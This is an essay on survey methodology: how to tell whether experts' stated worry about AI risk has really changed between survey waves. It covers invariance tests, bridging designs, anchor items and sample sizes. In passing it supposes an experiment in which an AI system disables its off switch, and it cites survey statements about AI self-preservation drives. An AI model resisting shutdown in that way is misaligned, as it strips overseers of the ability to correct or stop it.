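Daniel Oberski proposed in 2014 to measure how much non-invariance affects the result. For each constraint in the model, the analyst estimates how much the reported change would move if she relaxed it. In the example with one reworded question, the estimated rise in concern is 0.44 when intercepts are held equal. Letting the reworded item's intercept differ lowers this by 0.19, while doing the same for a sound item raises it by 0.06. The analyst can ignore constraints that barely affect her conclusion, even when the test for them is highly significant.

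Sensitivity analysis estimates how much drift it would take to undo a claimed shift. In another invented survey, 500 experts answer four questions about AI risk in each of two waves. Each question has a standard deviation of 1 and a loading of 0.7. The average answer falls by 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.24). If nothing has drifted, concern has fallen by 0.20 standard deviations.

| Items that drifted downwards | Drift per item that explains the whole fall | Drift per item that makes the remaining fall insignificant | Chance that the scalar test detects this smaller drift |
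|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.56 | 0.17 | 79% |
| Two | 0.28 | 0.09 | 32% |
| All four | 0.14 | 0.04 | 5% |

If only one or two items had drifted, the drift would have to be large to explain the whole fall, and the scalar test would almost certainly detect it. Smaller drifts that explain enough of the fall for the rest to be due to chance are easier to miss. A drift common to all four items would need to be only 0.14 to explain the whole fall, and the test has no power against it, so the 5% in the last row is the test's false-alarm rate.

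Whether 0.14 is plausible depends on evidence from outside the survey. That figure is smaller than the recalibration typically seen in patients in health research. The analyst could defend her claim if one question had drifted, but not if the organisers had moved the whole block of questions to come after a list of frightening scenarios or everyday harms.

When a survey relies on a single question, measurement drift as large as the reported change would explain all of it. ESPAI's share of worried researchers fell by ten points, and a drift of 5.5 points would make the remaining fall statistically insignificant. A drift of that size would not be extraordinary, since the four questions about catastrophe in the 2023 wave gave shares up to 13 points apart, although those questions differ from one another more than the same question would between two waves.

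### Do experts have one belief about AI risk?

All of these methods assume that the items reflect the same latent variable. For AI risk, the best available evidence on this comes from a small survey by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. The survey also went to about 100 doctoral students and to the safety researchers at a Cambridge fellowship programme. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field based the statements on 42 interviews with AI experts about risk, using Claude to extract the main objections. Respondents then read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and rated the statements again, but their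 views barely changed.

Field drew a network linking answers with a correlation of at least 0.25 and identified two groups of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to agree that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

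Field interprets the "tool" and "agent" groups of statements as two distinct worldviews, but they could also be opposite ends of one dimension. Someone who strongly believes that AI is a tool might score low on concern. The wording makes it harder to tell, because the "tool" statements are all reassuring and the "agent" statements are all worrying. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which strengthens the correlations within each group and weakens those between them, so one dimension can look like two. A factor model could allow for this tendency, but with 111 respondents the result would be fragile.

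The answers to individual statements suggest that one dimension is not enough to describe respondents' views. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. If these figures describe the same respondents, at least 20% would have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently find the public debate exaggerated and still want researchers to take the problem seriously.

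Industry staff agreed most that the risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 out of 5, compared with 1.57 among safety researchers. Yet they agreed least that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.86, against 2.14 for safety researchers). The published percentages imply only about 14 respondents in industry and 8 in safety research, so the second difference could easily be chance.

Field also found that people who knew less about safety research worried less. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% believed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field acknowledges that people interested in the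 subject may have been more likely to reply, and only 87 respondents reached the final third of the questionnaire. Field ran the survey once, so we can't tell from it whether these beliefs change together.

### Extinction, concern and support for safety research

Surveys often treat the probability an expert gives to extinction, her general concern about AI, and her support for safety research as signs of worry. Within one wave, experts who are high on one will probably tend to be high on the others, but that does not mean the averages will move together over time.

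If researchers found a much better way to control advanced AI, many experts would lower their estimate of extinction risk. Some would also want more safety research because it had proved worthwhile. General concern might still rise if misinformation or job losses were getting worse. An invariance test that treated all three as items for one latent variable would flag at least one of them as drifting, even though every respondent understood every question and answered accurately.

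ESPAI's results fit this loose connection. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome and support for safety research both rose between 2016 and 2022, but only the probability fell in 2023. Question order may explain some of the difference. Support also depends on whether researchers think the work is useful, so there was no strong reason to expect both to fall.

### Items that are parts or causes of the belief

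The factor model is reflective, meaning that the latent variable causes the answers. A researcher agrees with several worried statements because she is worried. In a formative measure, the items instead make up the thing being measured. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption. A survey can add up how much beer, wine and spirits people drink without assuming that beer drinkers also drink wine. If a country switches from beer to wine, total consumption may stay the same, but a factor model would register the change as drift in at least one question.

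The total risk of an AI catastrophe can work in the same way. For example, experts might estimate the probabilities of three routes to it that cannot happen together.

| Route to catastrophe | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 2% | 1% |
| Loss of control | 3% | 5% |
| Accident | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 6% | 7% |

The experts' total estimate rose by one point. An analyst who fits a factor model with the accident question as her anchor will conclude that worry did not change and that the other two questions drifted in opposite directions. If she anchors on misuse instead, she will conclude that worry fell, and if she anchors on loss of control, that it rose. None of these conclusions is useful, because the questions were never meant to be interchangeable measures of one attitude. Dropping the question that moved most, as an analyst might do under partial invariance, would leave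 out the largest risk.

Other items describe beliefs that can make experts more or less worried, such as Field's statements that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that self-preservation drives will emerge. If a widely reported experiment showed an AI system disabling its off switch, experts would change their answers to the first statement sharply, and their overall worry might rise a little. In the factor model, a change in worry moves all the items in proportion to their loadings, so the off-switch question would appear to have drifted.

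Correlations within a wave look similar whether worry causes an answer or the answer describes a cause of worry, so they may not reveal that a researcher has confused the two. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* therefore treats invariance as a causal question and recommends drawing diagrams of which variables affect which.

Leitgöb and colleagues describe the multiple indicators, multiple causes model, which can keep the two kinds of item apart. The analyst enters beliefs about off switches or machine goals as causes of concern, and uses only expressions of concern as items. She can also enter the survey wave as a cause. If the wave still affects the answers to one item after the model has accounted for concern, that item has drifted. A change of mind about off switches then counts as a change in belief, and the analyst can estimate how much it contributed to the change in concern.

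## How should the next survey wave be designed?

The fall in worry between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 waves is hard to interpret mainly because nobody collected the data needed to separate its possible causes. Organisers can collect such data in the next wave at little extra cost, mostly by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question.

### Bridging a change of wording

The survey at Nate Soares's Harvard talk adapted ESPAI's extinction question. Before the talk, the audience's mean probability was about 34 points higher than that of ESPAI's respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development and replaced the free-number box with ranges. The audience was also self-selected and answered more than two years after ESPAI's respondents, so nobody can tell how much each difference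 contributed to the gap. If the organisers had given a random half of the audience the original question, they could have estimated how much came from wording and format together.

This design is called a bridge. When organisers want to change a question, they put the old and new versions to random halves of one wave. In an invented survey of 1,200 experts per wave, these are the shares giving catastrophe at least a 10% chance:

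| Wave | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | not asked |
| 2 | 45% | 52% |
| 3 | not asked | 50% |

The figure rose five points from wave 1 to wave 2 under the old wording and fell two points from wave 2 to wave 3 under the new wording, a total rise of three points. Comparing the first figure directly with the last would give a rise of ten points, because it would include the effect of the wording change.

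The organisers can do the same calculation with a link, the difference between the two versions in wave 2, which is seven points. Subtracting it from the third wave's 50% gives 43% on the old wording's scale. Subtraction works badly for results far from the level at which the organisers measured the link. If only 5% gave a high answer in some later wave, the old-scale figure would be −2%. Using the ratio of the odds as the link avoids this. The new wording multiplied the odds of a high answer by 1.32 in wave 2, so dividing the odds by 1.32 converts 5% to 3.8%.

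Averages can be linked in a similar way:

old-scale answer = old mean + (old SD / new SD) × (new answer − new mean)

The means and standard deviations (SDs) come from the bridging wave. Suppose the old wording had a mean of 14% and an SD of 16 points, and the new wording had a mean of 16% and an SD of 20 points. A later mean of 12% on the new wording would then correspond to 14 + (16/20) × (12 − 16) = 10.8% on the old one.

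Linking makes the trend less certain. Without any rewording, the standard error of the change from wave 1 to wave 3 would be 2.0 points. With the bridge it is 3.5, because the two groups of 600 add sampling error. The 95% interval for the three-point rise then runs from a fall of four points to a rise of ten.

### Will the link hold in the next wave?

A link measured in one wave may be wrong in another because the gap between two wordings can shrink, as it did for the General Social Survey's questions about crime. If the seven-point gap in the example had shrunk to two points by wave 3, the old wording would have produced 48% in that wave, and the true rise since wave 1 would be eight points instead of three.

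American school testing offers a precedent. Reading scores in the National Assessment of Educational Progress dropped implausibly between 1984 and 1986, after the organisers rearranged the test booklets and changed the procedures. In 1988 they gave both versions to comparable random samples and found that the changes had caused much of the drop. Albert Beaton, a statistician who worked on the assessment, concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." When the assessment moved from paper to tablets in 2017, some pupils still took it on paper.

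The next wave should give the old and new questionnaires to halves of one sample, because differences between separate samples can be mistaken for effects of the questionnaire. This happened with the US government's monthly employment survey. Before introducing a new questionnaire in 1994, the government tested it for 18 months on a separate sample, which produced an unemployment rate about half a percentage point higher than the existing survey's. Later analysis attributed much less than half a point to the questionnaire, because the two samples also differed in other ways.

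Organisers can check whether the link between the old and new wordings has changed by keeping a small group on the old wording after the bridging wave. With 1,500 respondents, giving 300 the old version makes the new figure's standard error 12% larger than if everyone answered the new version, compared with 41% larger for an even split. The estimate of the link is only slightly less precise than with an even split, with a standard error of 3.2 points instead of 2.6. With two such waves, organisers could reliably detect a change in the link only if it were about 13 points or more.

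A bridge can also test how the material before a question affects answers. In the next wave, AI Impacts could randomly assign respondents to see ESPAI's "extremely bad" question after the 2022 lead-in about an intelligence explosion, after the 2023 list of everyday harms, or after neither. This would show how much the lead-in affects answers now, but not how much it did in 2022.

### Which ESPAI questions could be anchors?

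Organisers should choose the anchor items before they see the results, because the answers alone cannot show which items have stayed stable. ESPAI already has some candidates.

| Item | Waves with published results | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2022, 2023 | Describes the outcome fully and keeps its late position | Only a fraction of respondents see it |
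| The same, from loss of control | 2022, 2023 | As above | As above |
| Priority for safety research | 2016, 2022, 2023 | Longest record | Asks for a judgement relative to current effort, which changes |
| Concern about eleven harms | 2023 | Four graded answers, many items | Each harm can become more or less worrying on its own |

The first two are the best anchors for beliefs about catastrophe. AI Impacts could make them more useful by dropping the 100-year version and asking half the respondents the first question and half the second. Asking everyone both would let researchers measure how the answers correlate, but people tend to make their second answer consistent with their first.

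AI Impacts develops its questions by having test respondents think aloud while they answer. If it repeated this in each wave with a dozen researchers and a fixed script, it could compare across waves which outcomes they had in mind when they read "extremely bad". A dozen interviews can reveal a new interpretation, though not how common it is. Anchoring vignettes, in which respondents also rate fictional people, would provide another check.

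### What do validated AI-attitude scales offer?

Organisers could add a published scale instead of writing their own anchors. But the evidence for these scales comes from studies of the public, and most of them don't measure worry about catastrophe.

When Talik and colleagues compared Poland, Britain and the United States, the four-item scale failed the test of equal intercepts. This may be because Americans scored, on average, about half a point higher than Poles out of ten on three of the items, but 1.3 points higher on "I think I will use AI technology in the future". Talik and colleagues instead suspect a split between the three items about a person's own life and the one about humanity. They have not tested the scale over time. The scale would also suit AI researchers badly, since nearly all of them will use AI whatever they think of its dangers.

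A German scale did better. In *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,083 adults nine positive statements about AI in work, healthcare and education. Loadings were much the same across sex, age, education and employment, with one large exception among part-time workers. No intercept differed by more than 0.21 standard deviations, which they consider negligible, but that standard may be too loose for following a trend. If answers to a question follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.20 standard deviations moves the share above a cut-off from 40% to 48%. Participants answered only once, so the study can't show whether the statements work the same way a year later.

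A third study has the right design but no published invariance test so far. The *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German research institute, covers six surveys of American adults, mostly AI users, between September 2024 and July 2025. Every wave included the general twelve-item scale of attitudes to AI from which Gnambs and colleagues adapted theirs.

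The institute's *Database API Reference* gives Cronbach's alpha for each wave, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the items in a scale move together. For the twelve-item scale, alpha rose from 0.92 to 0.95, which implies the average correlation between items increased from about 0.49 to 0.61. For a scale of perceived risks and opportunities, it fell from 0.64 to 0.48, with a low of 0.39 in the fifth wave. Either change could come from a shift in the loadings or from drop-out, since only about half of the first group answered the last wave. An analyst could check for drop-out effects by recalculating alpha for only the people who stayed.

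The best evidence that questions about AI can keep their meaning between waves comes from a different subject, people's confidence that they can learn to use AI. *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, by Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, tested five statements about this confidence. The loadings and intercepts were equal across 12 countries, and strict invariance held over time in Finland. Such confidence is probably easier to ask about consistently than the chance of extinction.

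Organisers might do better to base a risk scale on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks on one five-step scale. The top step is defined by outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Explicit definitions leave less room for gamma change. But the study used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after feedback from the group, so a single questionnaire with the same questions might produce different answers.

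### Whom to invite

A panel shows which individuals changed their answers, while a fresh cross-section reflects the field's current membership. Organisers can run both in one wave by inviting a new sample along with some respondents from the last wave. Comparing the two groups' answers to the same questions also shows whether practice or drop-out has made the panel unrepresentative.

A panel needs to start large because many participants drop out. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports that the German institute's panel shrank from 1,007 people to 514 in ten months. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), 1,036 of 1,999 American adults remained after eight weeks of answering the same questions about the economy. Researchers may be more or less likely to stay, but an organiser should plan to lose half the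 panel.

The cross-section needs a fixed core. For ESPAI this could be authors at NeurIPS and ICML, whom AI Impacts has invited in every wave. The organisers can add venues as the field grows, as long as they report the core separately and give it the same weight in each comparison. They should record each person's venue, country, employer type and citations before sending invitations, so that they have this information for people who drop out or never reply.

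Changes in recruitment can also make survey waves harder to compare. In 2022, ESPAI's response rate was 8 to 9% before repeated reminders and about 17% after them, so people who replied after the reminders made up roughly half of the sample. If the organisers sent fewer reminders next time, they would lose many of these people, who may hold different views. Recording the date of each reply would let analysts compare early and late respondents within each wave.

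Katja Grace suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 to measure non-response bias. If 15% of those invited reply and 38% of respondents are worried, while 30% of a well-paid random sample of non-respondents are worried, the estimate for everyone invited is 0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 30% = 31%. This works only if most people in the well-paid sample accept.

### How many respondents are needed?

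The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. To distinguish 40% from 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 people per group.

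Testing whether the link between two wordings has held across waves takes far more answers. The organisers have to compare the gap between the wordings in one wave with the gap in another, so the sampling error of four groups adds up. Detecting a ten-point change in the gap requires about 770 people in each group, or 3,080 answers in all.

| Comparison | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings in one wave, or one wording in two waves | 385 | 770 |
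| The gap between two wordings, compared across two waves | 770 | 3,080 |

In 2022, ESPAI's two extinction questions had 149 and 162 answers. With groups of that size, the test had only a 43% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the wordings, and the difference would have had to be about 16 points for that chance to reach 80%. Even if AI Impacts asked the first question of an unlimited number of people in the next wave, a comparison with the 149 earlier answers would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a change smaller than about 11 points.

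A panel needs fewer people because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones. If the correlation between a person's yes/no answers in two waves is 0.6, about 154 people who answer both times are enough to detect a change from 40% to 50%. To allow for half the panel dropping out, organisers would need to recruit about 310.

Analysts can also keep graded answers instead of converting them to yes/no. If the answers, or their log-odds, are normally distributed, a shift that moves the share of yes answers from 40% to 50% equals a quarter of a standard deviation. Comparing averages would detect this shift with about 245 people per group instead of 385.

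### Small groups of experts

Some groups of experts are too small to reach these numbers. For example, organisers who want to follow AI safety researchers may be able to question only a few hundred people.

Survey designers can first cut the number of comparisons. If ESPAI's 738 respondents in 2022 had been split evenly between two wordings, each wording would have received 369 answers, close to the 385 required. A third wording would have cut that to 246. Naming one main comparison in advance also limits false alarms.

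When a sample includes much of a small population, its standard error is smaller than the usual formula implies. If 400 people work in a field and a random 200 of them answer, the standard error is √(1 − 200/400) = 0.71 times the usual value. This correction applies only to claims about those 400 people at that time, and the people who reply are rarely a random sample.

Pooling waves gives a more precise estimate of a link. If the organisers run the same split-ballot experiment in two waves, with 300 people per wording in each wave, the standard error of each link is 4.0 points and that of their average is 2.9. But averaging assumes that the link was the same in both waves, and with groups this small it could have changed by ten points without the difference being statistically significant.

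An informative prior allows for some change. Suppose earlier experiments suggest that a new wording adds four points, give or take three, and a small new wave finds twelve, give or take six. Weighting each figure by its precision (one divided by the squared error) gives the earlier evidence four times the weight of the new, and the combined estimate is 5.6 points, give or take 2.7. If experts have begun to read the question differently, the prior will pull the estimate towards an outdated value, so the organisers should also publish the new wave's figure.

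### What comparability costs

Anchors and bridges take up respondents' time. The nine German statements took about two minutes, so a dozen similar questions would add nearly three minutes to a survey like ESPAI, which takes about a quarter of an hour. A longer survey may discourage people from taking part. The last questionnaire in the German institute's study, *AI Trends_Wave6*, took 25 to 35 minutes. The study lost half of its participants even though the institute raised the pay each time and added a $10 bonus for completing all six waves, but it is unclear how much of that loss was due to length.

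Organisers can divide the questions among respondents by asking everyone a short core, plus two of three further blocks assigned at random to each person. With 1,500 respondents, 1,000 people answer each block and 500 answer each pair of blocks, so an analyst can still estimate how every question relates to the others. ESPAI already assigns questions at random, so it would mainly need a larger common core.

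Respondents also cost money. At $50 each, 3,080 people would cost $154,000, but they would answer the rest of the questionnaire too.

The hardest decision is whether to keep an outdated question. AI Impacts makes small edits to its task descriptions to keep them accurate. Each edit interrupts the trend a little unless a random group still sees the old text. A question about when AI will first do something becomes useless once AI has done it, and showing the old text to a random group cannot fix that. Organisers should retire such a question and start a new trend with its replacement. If a question is only clumsy, like ESPAI's 40-year option, keeping the flaw is usually better than losing the comparison.

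### What a report of a shift should disclose

Readers often see only the headline figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates" in expert surveys of when HLMI will arrive. But its figures go from about mid-century to 2061 and then to 2047, so the first change is toward a later date. The first figure also comes from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which asked different people and defined HLMI differently from the later surveys.

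A report that experts have changed their minds should include:

- the full questionnaire from each wave, with the wording, answer format and order of the questions
- whom the organisers invited, how they recruited them, and how many replied and dropped out in each wave
- the change in the fixed core group, weighted the same way in every wave
- the mean, the median and the share above any cut-off, with a statement of which one the organisers had chosen in advance
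- the results of any split-ballot experiment, the date of any link, and an interval that includes the link's error
- the questions used as anchors and the reason for choosing them, together with the trends in related questions
- the rules for handling zeros, "never" and missing answers, with all waves processed by the same code
- the number of comparisons the analysts made
- the amount of drift that would be enough to explain the reported change
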